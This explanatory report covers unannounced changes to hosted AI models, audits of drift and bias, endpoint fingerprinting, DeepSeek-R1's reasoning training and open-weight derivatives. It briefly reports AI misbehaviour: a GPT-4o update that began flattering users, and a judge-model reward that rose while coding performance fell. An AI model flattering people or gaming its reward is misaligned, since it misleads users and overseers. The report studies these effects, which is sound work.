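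OpenAI also disclosed some changes late. Its model release notes first mention the faulty o4-mini version in the entry announcing that version's withdrawal. They list the January 2026 cuts to thinking time in an entry dated 4 February. One of the cuts was accidental, and OpenAI corrected it that day.

Changes to how ChatGPT routes conversations between models have caused the most resentment. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them. Users then found ChatGPT switching models more widely. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post reproduced by Willison that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user complaining of "silent overrides". OpenAI's motive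 of protecting vulnerable people was reasonable, but users who did not ask could easily miss the switch. OpenAI later removed a different router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. That router had chosen between faster and more capable models. The Decoder, citing WIRED, described its removal as a quiet change that affected hundreds of millions of people.

Any such check can cover only the changes that OpenAI disclosed or somebody else noticed. Abraham and Bucknall gave OpenAI 23 of 37 points for its disclosure practices, the most of any developer they scored. But they found that no chatbot provider in their sample, including OpenAI, reveals which snapshot its chatbot uses.

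## Audits of hosted models, 2023 to 2026: one name, several models

Since 2023, outside researchers have looked for unannounced changes to hosted models by sending them the same questions months apart. They have also checked whether anyone can tell which version a provider is serving.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They gave each snapshot 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, about what guessing would achieve. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

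The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 followed it, writing 638 characters on average. For 17,077 it found the square root, listed the primes below that root and correctly concluded that none of them divides 17,077. In June it wrote about four characters, the length of "[No]", and called almost every number composite. Because half the numbers were composite, calling nearly all of them composite gives a score of about 50 per cent.

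The first version of the paper showed an even bigger fall in accuracy. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model with no ability to identify primes would score 100 per cent by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite".

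Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post on the blog AI as Normal Technology. They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, which the original test had left out. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so they called the models "equally awful". The March version typically listed the divisors to try, did not try them, and answered that none worked. They thought GPT-4's capability, which comes from months of pre-training, had probably stayed much the same while cheap, regular fine-tuning changed its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added in a talk that October that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model.

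Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers, which produced the 84 and 51 per cent figures. These numbers were easier to classify than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which were all products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. Someone who called every number that is even or ends in 5 composite, and every other number prime, would score about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used that shortcut, but its score can't show that it used a better method.

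Another task in the revised paper is better evidence because its answer is a number, so a bias towards "yes" or "no" cannot explain GPT-4's fall in accuracy. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent in March to 35.2 per cent in June. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June, when the average answer was ten characters long. GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem when asked, though a different prompt might still have got it to do so.

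Changes to GPT-4 caused problems for people who had built software on it, whether or not the model had lost ability. AI as Normal Technology conceded that a frustrated user would take little comfort from hearing that the model still had its old ability. Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but complained that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered both, though at the time it kept old snapshots available for only a few months.

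### What outsiders can check

Providers published much more by 2026, but outsiders still could not connect the documents to the models they were using. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers, which serve their own models, and seven hosts, which serve models made by others. They asked the providers 29 questions, such as whether a model's name identifies one fixed version and whether the provider describes changes in behaviour. The providers averaged 44.4 per cent of the 37 available points, with Meta lowest at 8. On a separate set of four questions, six of the hosts scored three and Fireworks AI scored two.

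The pattern behind the average is more informative:

| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a fixed snapshot that users can call | 5 |
| Say which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not explain which snapshot produced which results. Anthropic comes closest to providing this information. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust Anthropic to serve that snapshot through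 the API.

Aliases make old test results hard to interpret. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten releases in nineteen months, so a safety result for it means little without a date. Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but at most four describe changes in the behaviour of an existing version, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

The same model can also differ in filtering and availability from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku through its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

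Providers' terms of service may restrict researchers who want to test models themselves. Six of the nine providers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. Cohere is one of the six, although it has the highest percentage score for disclosure (22 of 35 points, because it has no chatbot to assess). In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and rules on which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

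Identifying a version reliably is technically possible. The host Replicate labels each version with a hash of its contents, much as CSET proposed for weapons inspections, and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and call the same version later. The evaluator must still trust Replicate to run the file it claims to run, but recording the hash would end the confusion over which file a safety report describes.

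One person assigned all of Abraham and Bucknall's scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere therefore means very little. The finding that no provider allows an outside check is firmer, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a single one would have disproved it. The scores also measure only what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't mean that a company secretly changes its models.

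### A bias audit repeated after a year

Companies and regulators often want an audit result that lasts. New York City, for instance, requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether results for hosted models stay accurate that long.

Facchini audited language models by having them choose investments for a fictional venture capital fund. Each model received a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then had to decide whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 API calls in total.

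Only one of the four models from the first round was still available for the second:

| Model | Released | What happened | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | August 2025 | Withdrawn from the service Facchini used, 14 May 2026 | Removal date only |
| mistral-large-2411 | November 2024 | Retired 31 May 2026 | 3 months |
| gemini-2.0-flash | February 2025 | Shut down 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
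| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | April 2025 | Re-audited; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

In all 16 of Facchini's runs, models from five developers gave more money to founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to those from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. When six models each judged six different pitches, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference was useful because it was large enough to track. Facchini does not claim that it is unfair, since investors may have good reasons to value such degrees.

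The bias measurements were less stable. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts under the same snapshot name a year apart. The average advantage for graduates of the elite universities shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. If nothing had changed, a difference this large across all nine measured effects would appear in about one in 200 comparisons. But no single effect passed Facchini's strictest test, so the evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence about any one bias.

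Facchini can't say why the pattern changed, because the 2025 records do not include the model name that the API returned. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed how it served it. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can affect the output of an unchanged model, so even a fixed snapshot may not behave the same way over time.

Replacing a model can also shift a bias to a measure that an auditor doesn't check. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But the gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

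Some of these differences may be noise. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew noticeably between September and October 2026, but Facchini repeated that audit only once and could not tell a real change from ordinary variation. Facchini's main explanation is that a whole class of models shares the same biases, while each audit result applies only to one model on one date. This explanation fits the first two rounds of data well, but Facchini developed it after seeing them, so they are a weak test of it.

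### How much notice customers get

The table of retired models shows that customers had about three months at best to find a replacement. Facchini compared these notice periods with the companies' written policies. For models in general release, Google promises no minimum notice, Together AI two to three weeks, Anthropic 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company cited neither.

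These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay available or unchanged, and all let the company change or end the service. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which Facchini could not see. One person classified all the documents, with help from a language model.

A provider can replace a model without breaking its customers' software. On 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated the change. An error message would have been more useful to a company that had audited the older model, because somebody would have noticed it. Customers can't reverse such a change themselves. An audit stays valid for longer if the organisation runs an open-weight model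 on its own machines.

### Detecting a change from outside

To tell whether a hosted model has changed, outsiders need to compare patterns across many answers, because two answers to the same question can differ even when the model is the same. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different texts in response to 1,000 identical requests, even with its randomness setting at zero. The number of people using a server can slightly affect its calculations.

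Parikh's method uses everyday questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also consistently differs from the others on some questions. Where others answer "lavender", one might keep answering "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Parikh asked 94 models up to 96 such questions, repeating each question eight times, and recorded how often each model gave each answer.

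To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculates how likely each of the 94 models would be to give the same answers. The estimated probability of one answer is (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V), where n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of times Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model. Suppose V is 20, model A answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, and model B never did. The probability of "petrichor" is then 0.61 for A and 0.01 for B, so one "petrichor" from the unknown model multiplies the odds of A over B by 61. Parikh combines the probabilities for all the answers and picks the model with the highest result.

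With 40 answers, the method picked the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. With one answer to each of the 96 questions, accuracy rose to 98.4 per cent. In a test of 14 models, with 31 questions asked twice, accuracy fell from 98 to 89 per cent when Parikh added the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and to 86 per cent when the prompt gave the model a name and a persona.

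Parikh then spent $7.20 checking 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Each endpoint was one host's version of one of 13 open models, and 92 matched the model advertised. One of the others, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be Google's Gemma 4. Its answers matched Gemma's, it identified itself as Gemma when asked, and OpenRouter billed for the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) that Gemma would have used. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was gone from OpenRouter. Another endpoint was probably serving the right model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not explain the remaining two.

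The same approach can monitor one model over time, if somebody saves a profile of it at the start. When Parikh questioned 14 models again, up to three months later, their most common answers were the same for 89 per cent of questions. But the method always picks the closest known model, so it could miss a modest update that still resembles the old version more than any other known model.

Parikh looked for smaller differences with a statistical test that measures how far an endpoint's answers are from those of other hosts serving the same model. The test then shuffles the labels showing which host gave each answer and measures the gap again, 1,000 times. If the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Parikh adjusted the results for the number of endpoints, so that on average no more than about 5 per cent of the differences flagged should be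 due to chance.

The test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four that had failed the identification check. The other 18 still resembled the claimed model more than any other, and some may have used different reasoning settings. The test also flagged two hosts that appeared to be serving the real Llama 4 Maverick. They looked unusual because Parikh had compared them with a pool that included the Gemma endpoint. A flag therefore shows that two hosts differ, but not which one is at fault.

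Parikh cites another method that uses one-word answers and gets 7.3 per cent of cases wrong when its threshold is set so that false alarms and missed mismatches are equally common. Model Equality Testing, another statistical comparison, did much worse when hosts had added hidden instructions, wrongly rejecting 67 per cent of honest models. Those rejections are errors if the tester only wants to confirm that the host is using the advertised weights, but a tester concerned with the answers users receive may want to detect hidden instructions too, because they can change those answers.

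Some of this hidden text shows up in billing. OpenRouter charged Parikh for 1,247 input tokens when he asked Grok 4.7 a one-line question, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Someone had evidently added a long passage before the question, though Parikh could not read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. Billing records do not show all hidden text, since five other models gave the correct current date with no extra tokens on the bill.

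All these methods would become less reliable if providers tried to defeat them. A host that recognised Parikh's published questions could send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but has not tested this. Even when a method correctly detects a change, it doesn't show how the change will affect users. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o had changed in April 2025 would not have known that it had started flattering people.

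### How quickly the leading model changes

Besides changing existing models, developers keep releasing better ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and that the lead had changed hands 17 more times by mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, just over three months.

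A regulator who took six months to examine the leading model would typically finish after three or four others had overtaken it, but the new leaders were often only slightly better. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025, it scored 144.6 to o1's 142.7, and their margins of error overlapped, so some changes of lead may be closer to ties. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift when it adds new data, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks.

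Models remain in service after they lose the lead. The four models in Facchini's first audit were available for about nine to 21 months, counting GPT-4.1's planned shutdown as its withdrawal. Regulators could therefore examine many models at least once while people were still using them. But a single examination would have missed whatever changed in GPT-4.1 while its snapshot name stayed the same.

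## Reasoning training, 2024 to 2025: a method that spread within months

OpenAI's o1, one of the models that led Epoch AI's index, was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming because of a new kind of post-training. About four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of its scores and published a method for achieving them. A government that only counted chips and watched for new data centres would not have predicted either advance.

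### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The thumbs-up signal in the April 2025 update rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing people, but a model cannot flatter its way to the solution of an equation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at the same problem, each ending in a final answer.
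2. A program scores each attempt. In maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's program on a set of test cases.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely, with limits on how far one adjustment can move the model.

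Step 3 calculates each attempt's group-relative advantage as A = (r − m) / s, where r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

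DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning. The model's answers still grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. In a longer answer, a model can check a step, find an error and try another approach.

Longer answers also take more computation, because the model runs a calculation for every token it writes. DeepSeek tested its finished model, R1, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8 per cent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, rising to more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with an average of 711 tokens. Asking GPT-4o each question 64 times and taking its most common answer did not close the gap. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, this raised its score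 only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, because each attempt starts from scratch and cannot correct an earlier one.

### From OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeek's recipe

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 44.6 per cent on the AIME and that the full o1, still unreleased, scored 74.4 per cent. The improvement varied by type of problem, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes only modest scores on an earlier version of its puzzle benchmark.

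OpenAI did not publish o1's training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. But it published graphs in which o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning or let the model reason for longer. Competitors could learn from the graphs that the approach worked and was worth scaling up.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with open weights and a paper explaining the rewards, formula and settings used in training. It had first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind its December 2024 release. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The training took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes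 mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding worked examples and further reinforcement learning, which took roughly another 80 hours on the same number of chips.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of both models at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes pre-training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and the experiments on a smaller model that made DeepSeek confident enough to scale up. The jump took eight days because DeepSeek already had a strong base model and the chips to train it. DeepSeek was also using a reinforcement-learning algorithm that its researchers had already published in 2024, so the four months between the two launches don't show how long it took to catch up.

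The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over single attempts. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| R1, January 2025 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
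| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

### What DeepSeek reproduced and what it did not

R1 matched o1 on the AIME and almost matched it in competitive programming, where it beat 96.3 per cent of human contestants compared with o1's 96.6 per cent. It trailed o1 on GPQA and on Aider, a code-editing test, where it scored 53.3 per cent to o1's 61.7. DeepSeek took the December o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China.

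A model can score well on an old exam because the questions were in its training data. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after they had trained it. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 80 per cent. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for writing style. Those votes are good evidence that the finished model was strong, but they provide little evidence about which parts of the method were responsible.

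DeepSeek may also have had unintended help, because the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To find out whether reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without such help, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This suggests that the method does not depend on examples copied from o1. However, DeepSeek ran the experiment itself, so it is weaker evidence than a replication by another laboratory.

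The method also failed on some smaller models. DeepSeek first tried it on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights). Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. The success of the smaller Qwen2-Math model, which specialises in mathematics, suggests that the quality of the starting model matters as well as its size.

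Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because they are hard to check automatically. When it used a second model to judge how helpful answers were, further training raised the scores that model gave but lowered performance on programming problems. Software engineering tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little training on them. R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The method improved performance much more in some subjects than in others, so it is risky to infer a model's general ability from its mathematics scores.

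### Copying the skill into smaller models

DeepSeek then used distillation to give smaller models some of R1's ability. It fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did not train the smaller models with reinforcement learning.

Distillation worked much better than training a small model directly with reinforcement learning. After DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6 per cent when trained by distillation instead. Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on the AIME, but it did much worse on GPQA, so its skill was narrower than the maths score alone suggests.

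Distillation makes capability less dependent on chips for every developer except the first, which has to train the stronger model. Others can then reproduce much of that model's skill with ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI retired o1-preview from its API, but DeepSeek cannot withdraw a method it has published or recall open weights.

### One model, two harnesses, two scores

A better harness can also raise a model's score without further training, as it did for GPT‑5.6 Sol. In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results with two harnesses on the same day. The model's best score across all reasoning settings was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

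With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward from one move to the next only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter added the two memory features that had helped GPT‑5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and summaries of older material, so that its plan could also carry over between moves.

The better memory mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning effort setting, including "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. The best run cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens overall. Changing the software around a model can therefore both improve its performance and reduce the computing it needs.

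ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one to use for comparing models because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. That interface provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with it. The higher figure shows what Astra can do with tools OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI argues that comparisons should use the settings it uses in its own products, since those best match real use. Both positions are reasonable. Someone measuring progress from one model to the next needs the same harness each time, but a regulator who wants to know what the public can do with a model should test it with the best harness available.

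Mixing the two figures exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many reports, including the technology news site's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, so the new model still accounts for a very large gain. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and better memory may help less with messier work.

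### How quickly AI training becomes more efficient

Researchers try to measure overall software progress by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. If developers need a third as much as a year earlier, efficiency has tripled.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts with a formula that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then treat better methods as if they made the model and the dataset larger. A model with N parameters in year Y performs like one with N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) parameters in an earlier year Y₀, where g is the rate of progress they want to estimate. They do the same for data. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that pre-training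 efficiency improved about threefold each year.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares this figure with a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold from a study of open models that removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many benchmarks into one scale of ability, and its estimate was higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

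*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, gives a far higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a level of capability that some model has already reached. The estimate covers both pre-training and post-training, and comes from a line fitted through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date.

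The difference matters a great deal for any rule based on chips. Suppose a training run needs 9,000 chips today. After two years of threefold annual progress, developers could get the same result with 1,000 chips. After two years of 60-fold annual progress, they would need two or three. The higher rate probably overstates how much easier it has become to build a capable model from scratch. Followers can distil a stronger model without paying to train it, and a reasoning model shifts some of the computation from training to use. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. But the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a regulator worried about who can obtain a dangerous capability, since that regulator may care more about followers than about leaders.

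All these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that better training data may explain most of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms.

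### Gains that appear only with large amounts of computing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these gains are available to everyone. Earlier research estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more computing it needed. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

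Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The biggest was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the trend to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023, which was well below what the largest models used. They estimate that at that scale, transformers and a better balance between model size and data together made training about 1,300 times more efficient. The other improvements they counted multiplied that by only 2.6.

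If they are right, developers with few chips have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual figures imply. These developers would also find it harder to discover new ones, because an important method may look unimpressive in a small experiment. DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models fit this pattern. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms could even be a result of larger training budgets, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models.

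The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning training. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models need much more computing for each answer. Limits on chips could still slow the search for the next such method. They would do less to stop it spreading once a developer had published it, because smaller companies could train their own models on the finished model's answers, as was done with DeepSeek's distilled models.

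## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen: copies and modified versions of open-weight models

In January 2025, DeepSeek put R1's finished weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, so developers could use the model without repeating its training. DeepSeek uploaded eight models: R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1. Within a week, other people had made more than 550 derivatives (models made from another model's weights). These had been downloaded 2.5 million times, compared with 540,000 for DeepSeek's own files. By 2 February, the Hugging Face user fdaudens, who tracked the release, had counted over 800 derivatives with more than 6 million downloads, compared with 2 million for the originals.

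About 1 million of the first week's downloads were of one file, a compressed version of a model that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen. A volunteer had compressed the model to fit on an ordinary computer. R1 itself has about twenty times as many parameters, and very few people own a machine that can run it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, spread faster than R1 by an early count. The smaller model, with about 20 billion parameters, had 2 million downloads, and the larger one had 430,000. The three most popular repackaged versions together had nearly 1.5 million, so this time most people downloaded the originals. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss in a compact format, which probably left volunteers with less to improve.

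### How people make a derivative

The most common way to make a model easier to run is quantization. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, and quantization rounds it to a number that takes fewer bits. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, and each small block of weights shares a scale by which those numbers are multiplied. If a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.28, the largest, ignoring signs, is 0.31, so the scale is 0.31 / 7, or about 0.044. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 3, −7, 2 and 6. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.13, −0.31, 0.09 and 0.27. The file shrinks to a little over a quarter of its original size. The model's answers usually change only slightly at 4 bits, but they change more at lower precision.

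Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of original weights, the new weights are W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Multiplying them still produces a correction for every weight in W. The correction can teach a model a writing style or the conventions of a specialist field. Its maker can share it as a small separate file or add it permanently to the weights.

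Merging requires no training at all. Someone takes two models that were fine-tuned from the same base and adds up their changes:

W_new = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

W₀ is the base model, W₁ and W₂ are the fine-tuned versions, and a and b set how much of each change to keep. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in a version trained on code and 0.47 in one trained on French, keeping both changes in full gives 0.51. The merged model may have both skills, or the changes may interfere with each other, so its maker has to test it.

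Many derivatives are just conversions to another file format. GGUF files work with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and MLX files are made for Apple's machines. Conversion often includes quantization, but it adds no new capabilities. A regulator would have much less reason to worry about a conversion than about a fine-tuned or merged model, which may behave in ways the original developer never tested.

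### Copying a model and running it

R1 has 671 billion weights, according to *The ATOM Report*, a survey of open language models (Lambert and Brand, 2026). At about 8 bits each, with some extra data, the weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in 700 × 8 = 5,600 seconds, or about 1.6 hours.

Running R1 is harder. It uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, but it needs quick access to all of them because the selection keeps changing. Holding the weights alone takes at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and users' conversations need additional memory. Llama.cpp can run very large models from a computer's ordinary memory, but much more slowly.

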